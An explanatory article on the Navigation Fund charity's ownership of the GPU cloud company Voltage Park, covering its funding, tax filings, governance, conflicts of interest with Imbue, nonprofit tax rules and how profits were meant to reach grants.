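# Voltage Park's ownership by the Navigation Fund

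## How a charity came to own a GPU cloud

Voltage Park was an American company that rented out computing power for artificial intelligence. It launched in October 2023 as a wholly owned subsidiary of the Navigation Fund, a grantmaking charity in Berkeley, California, backed by the cryptocurrency founder Jed McCaleb. In January 2026 Voltage Park merged with the software company Lightning AI, leaving the fund as a part-owner of the merged business.

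The industry calls such a company a GPU cloud. GPUs, or graphics processing units, are chips that do many calculations at once, which is most of the work of training and running AI models. A GPU cloud owns or leases thousands of them, keeps them in data centers and rents them out by the hour or by contract. Voltage Park's first fleet was all H100s, then Nvidia's most sought-after AI chip.

Voltage Park was a wholly owned subsidiary of the Navigation Fund, which means it was a separate company with its own managers, contracts and debts, but the fund held all its shares. The Navigation Fund was a 501(c)(3), the US tax category for charities. A 501(c)(3) has no shareholders and may not pay out profits to private individuals, but it can own some or all of a business.

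### From XRP to the Navigation Fund

McCaleb made his money as a founder of three cryptocurrency ventures: the trading platform Mt. Gox, the payments company Ripple and the blockchain project Stellar. Ripple's founders together received 20 billion units of its currency, XRP, a holding worth nearly $80 billion at its peak, according to Reuters' *Crypto billionaire's nonprofit buys $500 million of AI data center chips*. MEXC's *Ripple Founder Pivots $1 Billion From XRP Fortune Into New Investment* (2026) estimates $3.9 billion in XRP for McCaleb alone as of spring 2026.

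The Navigation Fund dates from 2022. Tax records call it Navigation Charitable Fund, and Cause IQ's *The Navigation Fund*, a profile drawn from its tax filings, also lists an older name, Further Future Foundation. The fund's largest gift was made to it under that older name. In 2023 the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, a charity in Mountain View that manages giving for many of the region's wealthiest people, granted $1.309 billion to "Further Future Foundation in Berkeley for sciences", in the words of Kindora's *About Silicon Valley Community Foundation*. The recipient, which had three employees, received more than a quarter of the $4.58 billion that the Silicon Valley Community Foundation (2024) reported granting that year.

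If the money was McCaleb's, it may have come through a donor-advised fund, the usual way for one person's fortune to pass through a community foundation. The donor gives cash, shares or cryptocurrency to the foundation and takes the tax deduction at once. The foundation then legally owns the money, and the donor recommends which charities should get it. No source shows that McCaleb had such a fund at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, and ABC News' *Where tech, politics & giving meet* notes that the foundation does not comment on specific donors.

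Circumstantial evidence still indicates that a donor was almost certainly behind the $1.309 billion. Silicon Valley Community Foundation makes some grants at its own discretion, but it describes those as serving people in San Mateo and Santa Clara counties. Berkeley is in neither county, and the foundation's grants to nonprofits in the two counties, from all its funds, totaled only $186 million in 2023.

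The Navigation Fund's receipts help narrow down who the donor was. For 2022 it filed a Form 990-N, the short notice that US charities file when they take in about $50,000 or less. In 2023 its only contribution was the community foundation's grant of $1,309,000,000. In 2024 its entire revenue was investment income, according to Grantable's *Navigation Charitable Fund*. So if McCaleb financed the fund, as Reuters reported, his money must have come through the community foundation. The foundation had also been receiving XRP from Chris Larsen, another Ripple founder, since 2013, according to LittleSis' *Investor in Chris Larsen*. The kind of account the money came from remains unproven, as does whether McCaleb was the only donor behind it.

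### Half a billion dollars of chips

By October 2023, the Navigation Fund had bought about 24,000 H100s for roughly $500 million, or a little under $21,000 each. It had then transferred them to Voltage Park because a for-profit company could run such a large cluster more efficiently, according to a TechCrunch report that Cryptonewz's *Crypto Billionaire’s Nonprofit Acquires $500M Worth of AI Chips for Generative AI* summarizes. Voltage Park planned sites in Texas, Virginia and Washington state, and its chief executive, Eric Park, told Reuters that all 24,000 chips would be in place by about February 2024.

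It was a good time to own H100s because AI hardware was scarce. Within months of ChatGPT's release in late 2022, companies were competing for the hardware to build rivals to it or products on top of it. *The AI compute shortage explained by Nvidia, Crusoe, & MosaicML* (2023), a write-up of a supplier panel convened by the venture capital firm SignalFire, attributes the shortage partly to the sudden jump in demand and partly to the difficulty of making modern GPUs. Nvidia had sold out of its high-end AI cards until 2024, and even Microsoft warned that a lack of hardware could disrupt its services.

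In its launch statement, Voltage Park called the market "broken". It said that many providers leased only large clusters, and only on multi-year contracts, when a small company might need a few machines for a few weeks. It also said that buyers faced long waits for delivery and that the big cloud companies charged hourly rates that startups and research labs often could not afford. Voltage Park wanted to make this infrastructure "accessible to all", from large enterprises and universities to young startups and nonprofits. It promised short leases and hourly billing, and the news item *More Cloud GPUs on the Way* gave a price of $1.89 an hour.

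At launch, though, the company offered only bare-metal access, meaning whole machines without a layer of software on top, for customers large enough to manage them. Its planned hourly service for smaller users was not yet available. The first users were commercial AI developers. Imbue was already using a cluster, and Voltage Park was preparing others for the chatbot company Character.ai and for Atomic AI. Imbue's chief executive, Kanjun Qiu, said Voltage Park had provided computing power much faster than other providers could have.

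### A company, not a nonprofit

Much of the launch coverage called Voltage Park a nonprofit. *More Cloud GPUs on the Way* described it as "a nonprofit north of Silicon Valley". Silicon UK's *Nonprofit Plans To Lease 24,000 Nvidia H100 GPUs For AI* opened with "Nonprofit Voltage Park" but a few paragraphs later correctly called the firm a nonprofit's wholly owned subsidiary. The mistake is easy to make because a nonprofit did buy the chips, as Reuters' headline reported.

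Voltage Park was a for-profit company. It could charge market prices, raise outside money by issuing shares, and merge with another business in exchange for stock, as it eventually did. Its income did not count as charitable just because a charity held its shares. The charitable part of the arrangement was the fund, which was to receive any profit.

### Five hundred million, nine hundred million, a billion

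It is also unclear how much money went in. In 2023, Reuters put the chips at roughly $500 million. Forbes covered the merger when it became public in January 2026, and ChainCatcher's *Lightning AI merges with Voltage Park, supported by Ripple co-founders* (2026) summarizes Forbes as reporting that Voltage Park was established with "a $900 million grant" from the Navigation Fund. Coinlive, summarizing the same article, has "$900 million in funding". Voltage Park's company profile advertised a "long-term capital foundation" of $1 billion.

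These figures need not conflict. The $500 million was the price of the chips alone. A working cluster also needs a lot of other equipment, including the InfiniBand network that lets the chips work together on one training run, and the company had to pay staff and data center bills before much rent came in. Blockchain News' *Voltage Park's $1 Billion Cloud Infrastructure Targets ML Compute Shortage* valued the whole installation at $1 billion at launch, when the fleet was still the original 24,000 chips. If that valuation is roughly right, most of the gap existed from the start.

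The other possible explanation is growth. Voltage Park later added 2,000 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips at its site in western Washington, and by the time of the merger the combined company owned more than 36,000 GPUs of several generations. At the 2023 price, 12,000 extra chips would have cost about $250 million, and the newer models are more expensive. The fund may have paid for them, or Voltage Park may have used loans or its own revenue. No source itemizes the $900 million or reports when the fund paid it, so any split between the first installation and later growth is a guess.

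### What the fund's accounts record

Readers can use the charity's accounts to check, at least roughly, whether the money was a "grant". A charity records a grant as an expense, which reduces its total assets. If it instead puts capital into a company it owns, it exchanges cash for shares and its total assets stay the same.

US charities report this on Form 990, their yearly public tax return. The most direct evidence would be in three of its attachments. Schedule D breaks down certain assets, Schedule I lists grants to US organizations, and Schedule R names related organizations, including subsidiaries. Cause IQ and Grantable publish the totals from the fund's returns without these schedules. The totals are still informative enough, because a sum this large would be hard to miss in them.

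| In millions of dollars | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Assets at start of year | about 0 | 1,308.1 |
| Revenue | 1,313.2 | 19.0 |
| Expenses, including grants | 5.1 | 39.3 |
| Assets expected at year end | 1,308.1 | 1,287.7 |
| Assets reported at year end | 1,308.1 | 1,289.5 |

In 2023, the year it bought the chips, the fund reported expenses of $5.1 million. A $500 million grant to Voltage Park would have been about a hundred times that. The fund made no such grant in 2024 either, when its nine grants totaled $35.1 million. Impala's *NAVIGATION CHARITABLE FUND* names three recipients, Vanguard Charitable, the Humane America Animal Foundation and New York University. A 2025 grant would not appear in these returns, but it could hardly have established a company two years earlier. "Grant" therefore seems to be a loose word for something else, whether it came from Forbes or from the summary.

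Two other treatments can be ruled out with some confidence. If the fund had kept the chips on its own books as equipment, it would have had to write off perhaps $80 million to $100 million of their cost each year, assuming a life of five or six years, but its expenses in 2024 apart from grants were only about $4 million. US law also allows some companies with a single owner to be treated as part of that owner for tax purposes, and the IRS instructions for Schedule R call them "disregarded entities". If the fund had treated Voltage Park this way, the company's rental income would have appeared in the fund's return, but Cause IQ shows no income from services or rent in 2023 and only investment income in 2024.

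The remaining explanation is that Voltage Park was a separate company and the fund held its shares as an asset, most likely valued at about what the fund had paid for them. NeuronFeed's *Voltage Park*, a company profile, calls the transfer of the chips an "initial capital contribution". The profile is a weak source and cites no accounts, but the phrase fits the numbers better than "grant" does.

So the fund's $1.3 billion of assets very probably includes Voltage Park, and the fund's income allows a rough estimate of the company's share. US Treasury bills paid around 5 percent in 2024, and at that rate $19 million is a year's interest on about $380 million. The remaining $900 million or so would then have earned nothing, as one would expect of shares in a young company that paid no dividends. The match with Forbes's figure may be a coincidence. Listed stocks or cryptocurrency can also produce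 no income, but their prices moved a great deal in 2024, while the fund's assets ended the year within $2 million of the total calculated from its revenue and spending. An unlisted holding is therefore the better explanation, unless the fund carried listed stocks or cryptocurrency at their purchase price.

Granted AI's *Navigation Charitable Fund* lists the fund's revenue as $19 million and its "annual income" as $441.4 million, probably because the IRS's income figure counts the full proceeds when a charity sells an investment, while revenue counts only the gain. If so, the fund sold or cashed in about $420 million of investments during the year. GetHoldings' *Navigation Charitable Fund* gives the same $441.4 million as yearly revenue, which would wrongly suggest a large new gift or a very profitable subsidiary. The fund could have passed some of the proceeds on to Voltage Park as further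 capital, or bought new bonds as the old ones matured; the totals would be the same either way.

The fund never had the full $1.3 billion available for grants. Somewhere between $500 million, the amount of the first purchase, and $900 million, the figure Forbes reported, was tied up in a single company whose main assets were computer chips, which lose value quickly.

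## Who controlled Voltage Park

The Navigation Fund, a charity, held every share of Voltage Park. The fund's board of three or four people decided how to vote those shares, so it had the final say over the company. It would normally have used that power indirectly. In an ordinary American corporation, the shareholders elect the directors, who approve the biggest decisions, such as large loans, and appoint the chief executive to run the business. A sole shareholder can usually replace all the directors by signing a written resolution, and a merger generally needs its consent.

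### The fund's board and staff

The fund's 2024 return, which Grantable reproduces in part, lists four board members and two senior executives.

| Name | Position | Hours a week | Pay in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seemay Chou | Board chair | 1.5 | None listed |
| Jeff Gramm | Board member | 1.5 | None listed |
| Jen Pahlka | Board member | 0.5 | None listed |
| Randall O'Reilly | Board member until July 2024 | 1 | None listed |
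| David Coman-Hidy | President | 40 | $360,904 |
| Andrea Gunn | Executive vice president | 40 | $295,626 |

Together, the board members reported four and a half hours of work a week before O'Reilly left and three and a half afterwards. Those hours had to cover a grants program as well as a company that had cost at least $500 million. The figures are estimates, and Grantable does not show hours spent at related organizations, which Form 990 lists separately, so a board member who was also a director of Voltage Park could have given the company much more time.

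The other staff on the list are a director of grants and operations and three program officers, who cover criminal justice reform, farm animal welfare and open science. Nobody on the list has a title connected with investments or computing, so the board and the two executives were probably responsible for overseeing Voltage Park, perhaps with outside advisers.

Coman-Hidy may have joined the fund after it bought the chips, its largest decision. Cause IQ gives his 2023 pay as $80,062, less than three months' pay at his 2024 salary. That would put his start around October 2023, after the purchase. If his first salary was lower, he started earlier.

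It is less clear who chose the board. At many charities the sitting directors elect their successors, but a charity's bylaws can also give an outsider the right to appoint and remove directors. A donor with that right could control a board without joining it. No published account of the fund describes its rules for choosing directors. The fund should have included its bylaws in its application for tax exemption, and federal law entitles anyone to ask a charity for a copy of that application.

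### Voltage Park's executives and its unnamed directors

Eric Park was chief executive when Voltage Park launched, and Ozan Kaya later took over. The company appears never to have published its directors' names, and private companies in the United States rarely have to.

The available evidence does not indicate whether the Navigation Fund put its own board members or executives on Voltage Park's board. If it did, the fund would have been closely involved in prices, customers and borrowing. If the board consisted of outsiders or the company's own managers, the fund might have done little more than read reports and keep the power to step in. Both arrangements are common.

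### McCaleb's formal role

Reuters reported at the launch that McCaleb did not operate either organization or sit on either board. The fund's 2024 return is consistent with this, since his name is not on Grantable's list. So although McCaleb's fortune apparently paid for Voltage Park, on paper he had no vote on it.

The fund's chair, however, is McCaleb's spouse, Seemay Chou. In their joint letter for the Giving Pledge, a public promise by wealthy people to donate most of their money, the couple write of giving away "the vast majority of our wealth" (Chou and McCaleb, 2025, *Seemay Chou and Jed McCaleb*). They also work together at the Astera Institute, a nonprofit that McCaleb finances to support science and technology. Astera Institute's *Leadership* lists both as co-founders, with McCaleb in charge of its neuroscience and AI research and Chou as president of its foundation. In the podcast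 interview *Seemay Chou, CEO of Arcadia Science, on metascience*, Edwards introduces her as both an Astera board member and chair of the Navigation Fund.

None of this contradicts Reuters. Chou had one of three or four votes, and she has her own career as a biologist and chief executive of the research company Arcadia Science. There is no evidence that McCaleb told her or anyone else how to vote. But a donor whose spouse chairs the board can know what the fund is doing and make his views known without having a seat. It is fair to say that McCaleb had no formal role, but the evidence does not support the much stronger claim that the fund was independent of him.

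### Imbue as customer and investment

These overlapping roles could matter in the case of Imbue, one of Voltage Park's first customers. In September 2023, the month before Voltage Park launched, Imbue raised $200 million at a valuation of more than $1 billion. Astera led the round, according to *Latham Advises Astera Institute on Investment in Imbue* (2023), a notice from Latham & Watkins, the law firm that advised Astera on the deal. Nvidia, which made Voltage Park's chips, also invested.

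Konrad and Cai reported in Forbes that McCaleb had met Imbue's founders, Kanjun Qiu and Josh Albrecht, nearly a decade before the round and used to visit the group house they ran for founders and AI researchers. When the company, then called Generally Intelligent, raised $20 million, McCaleb invested the most. He told Forbes that Imbue needed "a bunch of money, because you need GPUs". Imbue's founders thought a nonprofit would be more patient than a venture capital firm, but McCaleb said he still wanted "venture-style" returns in the long run.

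McCaleb and Astera had a stake in Imbue's success, and Imbue was renting machines from Voltage Park, which belonged to a different charity, the Navigation Fund. The conflict of interest is over price, because Imbue and its shareholders gain from cheap computing, while the Navigation Fund gains when Voltage Park's customers pay more.

Konrad and Cai wrote that Imbue had access to 10,000 H100s. They did not name the supplier, but if Voltage Park supplied all of them, Imbue had more than 40 percent of the original fleet. Running 10,000 chips around the clock for a year takes 87.6 million chip-hours, which would cost about $166 million at the $1.89 an hour quoted at Voltage Park's launch. That was most of the money Imbue had just raised. A customer of that size would normally get a discount, and every ten cents off the hourly price would have cost Voltage Park about $8.8 million a year.

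Part of any discount to Imbue would have stayed among nonprofits, because Astera owned some of Imbue. The rest would have gone to Imbue's founders and private investors, possibly including McCaleb if he kept the shares from his earlier investment. H100s were so scarce in 2023 that priority access could be worth as much as a lower price.

The deal also made commercial sense. A new GPU cloud with thousands of chips to rent out benefits from having a large customer on the first day, and Imbue had money and needed chips immediately. Nothing published shows what Imbue paid, so it is impossible to say whether it got a favor.

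US law allows a public charity to do business with its insiders at a fair price. Under section 4958 of the Internal Revenue Code, an insider who gets more from the charity than they give must return the excess and pay a 25 percent tax on it, which rises to 200 percent if the insider does not correct the deal in time. Board members and their spouses count as insiders. A company counts only if insiders hold more than 35 percent of its voting power, and it is not known whether McCaleb and Chou held that much of Imbue. As a precaution, a conflicted director usually leaves the discussion while the others compare the price with the market and record their reasons. It is also not known whether Chou stepped aside on Imbue, or whether the question ever came before the fund's board.

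### The limit on foundation-owned businesses

Owning all of a company would have been a serious legal problem for a typical private foundation. In 1969 Congress added section 4943, the excess business holdings rule, to the tax code, partly to stop wealthy families from using tax-exempt foundations to keep control of their companies. A private foundation may generally hold no more than 20 percent of a business's voting stock. Shares held by "disqualified persons", who include large donors, the foundation's managers and the families of both, count toward that limit.

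The penalties are severe enough to force a sale. If a private foundation owned all of a company worth $500 million, the excess would be 80 percent of the shares, or $400 million. The first tax would be 10 percent of the excess, or $40 million. If the foundation still failed to sell in the time allowed, it would owe a second tax of 200 percent of the excess, or $800 million.

The rule has several exceptions. Two depend on the size of the holding, and neither could have covered Voltage Park, which had a single shareholder with 100 percent. The first lets a foundation keep up to 2 percent of a company, whatever its insiders own. The second raises the limit on the combined holdings of the foundation and its insiders from 20 to 35 percent when someone unconnected with the foundation has effective control of the business.

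Foundations also get five years, and sometimes ten, to dispose of shares they receive as a gift or bequest. The extra time is meant for foundations that inherit a family company. The Navigation Fund received money, bought chips and put them into a subsidiary, so it probably would not have qualified.

Another exception covers businesses that earn at least 95 percent of their gross income from passive sources such as dividends, interest and rent. Voltage Park's income came from renting out computers, which does not qualify. The tax definition of rent covers only payments for land and buildings, plus small amounts for equipment leased with them.

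A foundation may also own a business that is "functionally related" to its charitable purpose, as a museum's restaurant can be. The work itself must advance that purpose, and the statute expressly excludes the foundation's need for income and its use of the profits as grounds. Sending all of Voltage Park's profits to good causes would therefore not have been enough. Renting chips to universities and nonprofits at low prices might have supported a claim that the business was functionally related, but the first named users were all commercial developers.

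The regulations do not count "program-related investments" as business holdings. The main purpose of such an investment must be charitable, and making money may not be a significant purpose. The best argument for putting Voltage Park in this category is its promise to make computing "accessible to all", since a foundation could say that it was correcting a shortage that shut out small laboratories. But the company rented at commercial prices and its profits were supposed to finance the fund's grants, which makes it hard to maintain that income was not a significant purpose.

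The exception that comes closest is section 4943(g), which Congress added in 2018. People in the field call it the Newman's Own exception, after the food company that the actor Paul Newman left to his foundation. It allows a private foundation to own an entire business under these conditions:

- The foundation holds all the voting stock throughout the year, and acquired its ownership by some means other than purchase.
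- Within 120 days of the end of each year, the business pays the foundation all its net operating income, after taxes and a reasonable reserve.
- No substantial contributor to the foundation, and no relative of one, is a director, officer, manager, employee or contractor of the business.
- Most of the foundation's directors are neither directors or officers of the business nor relatives of a substantial contributor.
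- The business has no outstanding loan to a substantial contributor or a relative.

Voltage Park met the 100 percent condition until the merger of January 2026. It is less clear whether the fund acquired its shares by purchase. The fund did not buy an existing company, the obvious meaning of the word, but it did contribute property it had bought and received the company's shares in return. The subsection does not define "purchase", so a cautious lawyer would have worried about this. Voltage Park never published the accounts needed to check the payment condition.

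The arrangement fits the exception's independence requirements well. If McCaleb counts as a substantial contributor, he could not be a director or manager of Voltage Park, and by Reuters' account he was neither. Chou could chair the fund as long as most of her fellow board members were unrelated to McCaleb. On a board of three, Gramm and Pahlka would be enough outsiders, provided that neither was a director or officer of Voltage Park. Chou could not have held any job or board seat at the company. The names of Voltage Park's directors are missing, so the test can't be completed.

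The arrangement's fit with this exception does not show that the fund planned it that way. Keeping a donor off both boards also makes sense for reputational reasons, and the exception matters only to private foundations.

### Public charity or private foundation

Websites differ on whether the Navigation Fund is a private foundation or a public charity. The EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, describes it as a private foundation. Two other sites republish tax data. GetHoldings lists the fund as a public charity that has been tax-exempt since March 2023, while Grantable labels its data as coming from Form 990-PF, the tax return for private foundations.

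The fund's own filings are better evidence, and they indicate that it is a public charity. A private foundation of any size must file Form 990-PF every year and may not file Form 990 or Form 990-N instead. Cause IQ lists a Form 990 for the fund for 2023 and a Form 990-N for 2022.

Grantable's label looks like a standard caption, since it covers both years of data, including 2023 figures that match the Form 990 to the dollar. The site's fields for "qualifying distributions" and "distributable amount", which apply to private foundations, are both blank. The fund's spending is slight further evidence that it is not a private foundation. Private foundations must pay out roughly 5 percent of their investment assets a year, which would be about $65 million on $1.3 billion, and the fund gave $35.1 million in 2024. That alone would prove little, because foundations have until the end of the following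 year to pay.

The excess business holdings rule generally does not apply to public charities, so the Navigation Fund probably did not need any of the exceptions above. It does apply to some "supporting organizations", which qualify as public charities through their ties to another charity instead of through broad support. Schedule A of the fund's Form 990 would show which type of public charity it is. No published document states the legal basis on which the fund held Voltage Park.

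Donor-advised funds, though legally part of a public charity, are also subject to the 20 percent limit. If McCaleb's money was in such a fund at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, the fund could not have owned Voltage Park outright, but a separate public charity could after the money moved there.

An organization with one enormous gift can count as publicly supported, depending on who gave it. The usual test is whether at least a third of the organization's income over five years came from the public. A gift from one person counts as public support only up to 2 percent of the total, so a charity with a single rich donor fails. A grant from another publicly supported charity, such as a community foundation, normally counts in full because that charity has already collected its money from many people.

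Counted in full, the community foundation's $1.309 billion makes public support 99.7 percent of the Navigation Fund's income for 2023. If the same money counted as a gift from one individual, only $26.3 million of it would be public support, or 2 percent, which is far below one third and also below the 10 percent minimum for a more flexible version of the test. For its first five years, a new charity can also qualify on the support it reasonably expects to receive.

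Under one safeguard already in the regulations, a grant does not count in full if the original donor earmarked the money for the charity that ends up with it. Advice from the holder of a donor-advised fund has not usually counted as earmarking, because the sponsoring charity may refuse it.

In Notice 2017-73, published in December 2017, the IRS proposed to treat a grant from a donor-advised fund as coming from the donor who had financed the account, so the 2 percent cap would apply. The charity could count a community foundation's grant in full only if the foundation confirmed that the grant did not come from such an account or that no donor had advised it. The IRS asked for comments, but no final rule appears to have followed. Its proposed regulations of November 2023 on donor-advised funds dealt with other questions. The notice therefore did not affect how the Navigation Fund could count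 its grant in 2023.

That grant will stop helping the fund even without a new rule, because the test covers a rolling five-year period and 2023 drops out when the fund reports on 2028. The fund's only income in 2024 came from investments, which does not count as public support. Unless it finds new public support, the fund could become a private foundation around 2029, and the 20 percent limit could then apply to any stake it still has in the merged company.

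## How profits were meant to reach charitable grants

When Voltage Park launched, Reuters reported that "any profit" it earned would go to the Navigation Fund. The promise covered only the money left after the company paid its costs, not all its revenue. A GPU cloud can take in hundreds of millions of dollars a year from customers and still make no profit.

Reuters reported the promise about profits in one sentence, with no deadline, minimum payment or definition of profit. PYMNTS, a payments news site, repeated it and credited Reuters, and Silicon UK reported it in similar words. No published contract or charter bound the company to it. The fund held all the shares, so no other owner could have received the profit. In that sense the promise added little, and it left open when the company would pay.

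### From a customer's payment to a grant

If a startup rents H100s for a month, Voltage Park first has to use the payment to cover data center hosting (space, cooling and network connections) and the electricity the chips use. It also has to pay for staff, repairs, insurance and interest on any loans.

The next cost is depreciation. The chips lose value every year, and accountants spread their purchase price over the years of expected use. This annual charge isn't a cash payment, but a company that ignores it and pays out all its cash will have no money to replace the chips when they become obsolete.

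Federal corporate tax then takes 21 percent of taxable profit, and states may take more. Tax law lets companies deduct the cost of computers quickly, so a new GPU cloud company may owe little at first and more later. The directors can pay the remaining profit to the fund as a dividend. The fund uses this money to cover its own salaries and overheads, which were about $4 million in 2024, and can grant the rest.

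### Why dividends reach a charity untaxed

Charities pay tax on some business income. Congress created the unrelated business income tax in 1950 to stop exempt organizations from competing unfairly with taxed companies, according to *Unrelated Business Income Tax*, a guide from the Association of American Universities. The tax applies to a business that a charity runs regularly and that is not substantially related to its charitable purpose. If the fund had rented out the chips itself at commercial rates, it would probably have owed this tax on the profit.

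Section 512 of the Internal Revenue Code excludes "all dividends" from a charity's unrelated business taxable income, and IRS guidance repeats the exclusion. A special rule applies to payments from a company the charity controls, such as a wholly owned subsidiary. According to the IRS's *Publication 598*, that rule covers interest, annuities, royalties and rents, but not dividends.

The company's own tax explains why the fund would owe tax on interest from Voltage Park but not on dividends. If Voltage Park earned $100 and paid it out as a dividend, the company would first owe $21 in federal tax and the fund would receive $79. If it instead paid the $100 to the fund as interest on a loan, the company could generally deduct the payment and owe nothing, so the law taxes the fund. At the same 21 percent rate, the fund would again keep $79. The business's profits were therefore still taxed when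 the fund owned the chips through a subsidiary, but the company paid the tax before the money reached the charity.

Dividends can become taxable if a charity borrows money to buy the shares. The Navigation Fund had a $1.309 billion gift to draw on, so this probably did not apply.

### Who could order a payout

A company's directors decide whether to pay a dividend. State law generally forbids dividends that would leave the company unable to pay its debts, and lenders often add their own limits. Voltage Park's website lists one director, Saurabh Giri, who was also its chief product and technology officer, so at least one person with a vote on dividends also ran part of the business that would otherwise keep the money.

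The fund could overrule the directors by replacing them, but it might have had good reason to leave profits in the company. Reinvested profit made the fund's shares more valuable, but it paid for no grants until the company declared a dividend or the fund sold shares. Unlike the Newman's Own exception, the promise did not require a payment every year, so a board could reinvest all the profit without clearly breaking the promise.

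A publicity blurb for the 2025 AI DevSummit conference describes Voltage Park as a nonprofit's subsidiary that "prioritizes advancing AI capabilities over short-term profits". Advancing AI capabilities was not one of the fund's charitable causes. If the company gave up profit for that purpose, the fund's grantees would have had to wait for their money or go without it.

### How much profit could there have been?

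Voltage Park never published its accounts, so these figures are illustrative. Over the 8,760 hours in a year, 24,000 chips provide about 210 million chip-hours. Renting out all of those hours at the 2023 starting price of $1.89 each would bring in about $397 million.

No GPU cloud rents out every hour. Machines break, contracts end and new customers take time to arrive. The table shows what happens at lower rates of use, with these assumptions about costs:

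- Hosting and power cost $65 million a year. Each chip, with its share of the server and cooling, needs 1.4 kilowatts, at $160 per kilowatt a month.
- Staff, repairs, software, insurance and everything else cost $35 million.
- The $500 million of chips wear out evenly over five years, which adds $100 million a year.

Costs stay the same when chips are idle, because data centers usually charge for reserved capacity. The tax column uses only the federal rate and ignores early deductions.

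| Share of hours rented | Revenue | Running costs | Wear on chips | Profit before tax | Profit after tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $397 million | $100 million | $100 million | $197 million | $156 million |
| 80% | $318 million | $100 million | $100 million | $118 million | $93 million |
| 60% | $238 million | $100 million | $100 million | $38 million | $30 million |
| 50% | $199 million | $100 million | $100 million | −$1 million | −$1 million |

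If use falls from 80 to 60 percent, revenue drops by a quarter and profit by two thirds. Price matters about as much. At 80 percent use, each ten-cent change in the hourly price changes revenue by $17 million a year. Large customers on long contracts usually pay less than the advertised rate.

Depreciation may also be too low in this example, because it covers only the chips. If the original installation cost the whole $900 million that Forbes reported and wore out in five years, depreciation would be $180 million a year. Profit before tax at 80 percent use would then be $38 million instead of $118 million, and the company would need to rent out about 70 percent of its hours to break even. Some of the money probably paid for later expansion or for equipment that lasts longer, so the actual profit is likely between these two figures.

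The 50 percent row shows why the definition of profit matters. The company makes a small loss, so under a strict reading of "any profit" the fund would receive nothing. Yet the company collects $99 million more in rent than it spends on running costs. It could send that cash to the fund and let the fleet run down, or keep it to buy new chips.

Breaking even would also have left the fund worse off than if it had never bought the chips. In Treasury bills at about 5 percent, $500 million would have earned $25 million a year with almost no risk. Under the table's assumptions, Voltage Park had to rent out about 58 percent of its hours to match that after tax.

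### The fund's income and grants in 2024

Any dividend from Voltage Park that the fund recorded as income in 2024 was at most about $19 million. Grantable lists revenue of $18,953,079 from the fund's tax return for that year, all of it investment income. Form 990 combines dividends and interest on one line, so that total could include a payment from Voltage Park. The payment could have made up the full total only if the fund's other investments earned nothing. Ordinary interest could account for the whole amount, so the dividend was probably small or zero.

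Schedule R of the return has a line for dividends from related organizations, so it would show whether Voltage Park paid the fund any. It could also show whether the fund invested more capital in the company. The totals do not rule out that Voltage Park returned part of the fund's original investment, because the fund would then have exchanged some of the value of its shares for cash, with no effect on revenue.

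Any payments from Voltage Park were not enough to cover the fund's grants. The fund awarded $35.1 million, $16 million more than its entire income. Its total expenses were $39.3 million, $20 million more than its income. It covered the difference from its assets, which came almost entirely from the 2023 gift.

The company did not expect to finish installing its chips until about February 2024, and a business in its first full year often needs its cash, so a year without a large dividend does not mean that anyone broke the promise. But grants in 2024 depended on the money the fund had not put into chips.

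The fund's 2025 figures do not appear to be public yet. A charity whose financial year ends in December can extend its filing deadline to mid-November. According to Cause IQ, the IRS received the fund's 2023 return on November 15, 2024, and Cause IQ posted the numbers the following March. On the same timetable, the 2025 figures would appear in early 2027.

The fund says it now gives much more, "over $60 million annually" according to its home page, *Advancing bold solutions to the world's most urgent problems*. Giving may have grown since 2024, or the figure may include other donors' money, since the page also offers regranting and pooled funds. If the fund spent $60 million a year of its own money on grants, plus $4 million on overheads, the roughly $380 million it seems to have kept outside Voltage Park would last between seven and eight years at 5 percent interest. After that it would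 need new gifts, dividends or a buyer for some of its shares.

### What the grants pay for

The same home page lists three causes: climate change, farm animal welfare and criminal justice reform in the United States. The climate program supports research and advocacy to limit or remove emissions. The farm animal program aims to reduce suffering in factory farming, and the criminal justice program supports work to reduce imprisonment. The fund also supports work on nuclear safety through Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors, according to text from its website quoted in Granted AI's *Navigation Fund*.

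Tax records show only part of where the money ends up, because most of it passes through other charities. The fund's description of its 2023 work, reproduced by Cause IQ, lists $2 million for 17 farm animal groups, $1.6 million for 14 criminal justice groups and $375,000 for five climate groups. Of these 36 organizations' funding, the Cause IQ profile shows little detail, naming only two direct grantees, Food System Innovations and Vanguard Charitable.

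The pattern continued on a larger scale in 2024. Grantable's *Open Science Grants* lists a largest grant of $15.38 million and reports that 44 percent of the year's dollars went to Rhode Island and 41 percent to California. The largest grant almost certainly went to Vanguard Charitable, since Impala lists $17.1 million in total for that charity, the sum of this grant and the $1.75 million it received in 2023. The California money is consistent with a grant to the Humane America Animal Foundation in Claremont.

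Vanguard Charitable manages donor-advised funds, so the Navigation Fund could recommend later grants from an account there. The Navigation Fund's own tax return would not name the groups that received those grants. Passing money through another charity can save a small staff a lot of paperwork, but it also prevents the public from tracing the profits to their final use.

In 2024 the Navigation Fund committed $7.8 million over two years to animal welfare organizations across Europe, according to Farmed Animal Funders' *EU Policy Portfolio*. The fund gave New York University $5 million for what Grantable's listing describes only as a "new program area". The median direct grant was $70,000.

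The fund also supported open science, which aims to make research freely available. In 2025 it invited proposals for using AI in open science, in fields such as biology and chemistry, according to Research Connect. The fund has closed its open science program, but the work continues at Astera, McCaleb's science nonprofit.

The fund's spending on AI safety is less clear. A 2023 job announcement cited by the EA Forum was for someone to lead the distribution of "$20M annually for AI safety", but the forum's own article gives $20 million as the yearly target for all the fund's causes. By early 2026, the fund's home page listed no AI safety program. Granted AI has a listing called "AI Safety and Governance" under the fund's name, but the website text it quotes does not mention the subject.

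The fund's closest identifiable work to AI safety concerns digital sentience, the possibility that AI systems could have experiences that matter morally. The fund, Longview and Macroscopic Ventures jointly offered research fellowships on the subject. Longview Philanthropy's *Research Fellowships on Digital Sentience* notes that the fund has since transferred this work to Astera. A $47,000 grant in 2024 paid a public relations firm for logistics on a digital sentience project. No public record identifies any money for AI safety, though some may have passed through an intermediary.

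### Cheap and donated computing

Voltage Park could also benefit the public directly by renting out computing cheaply or giving it away, but this would reduce the profits promised for grants. Once the company is paying tax, each dollar it takes off a customer's bill leaves up to 79 cents less for the fund.

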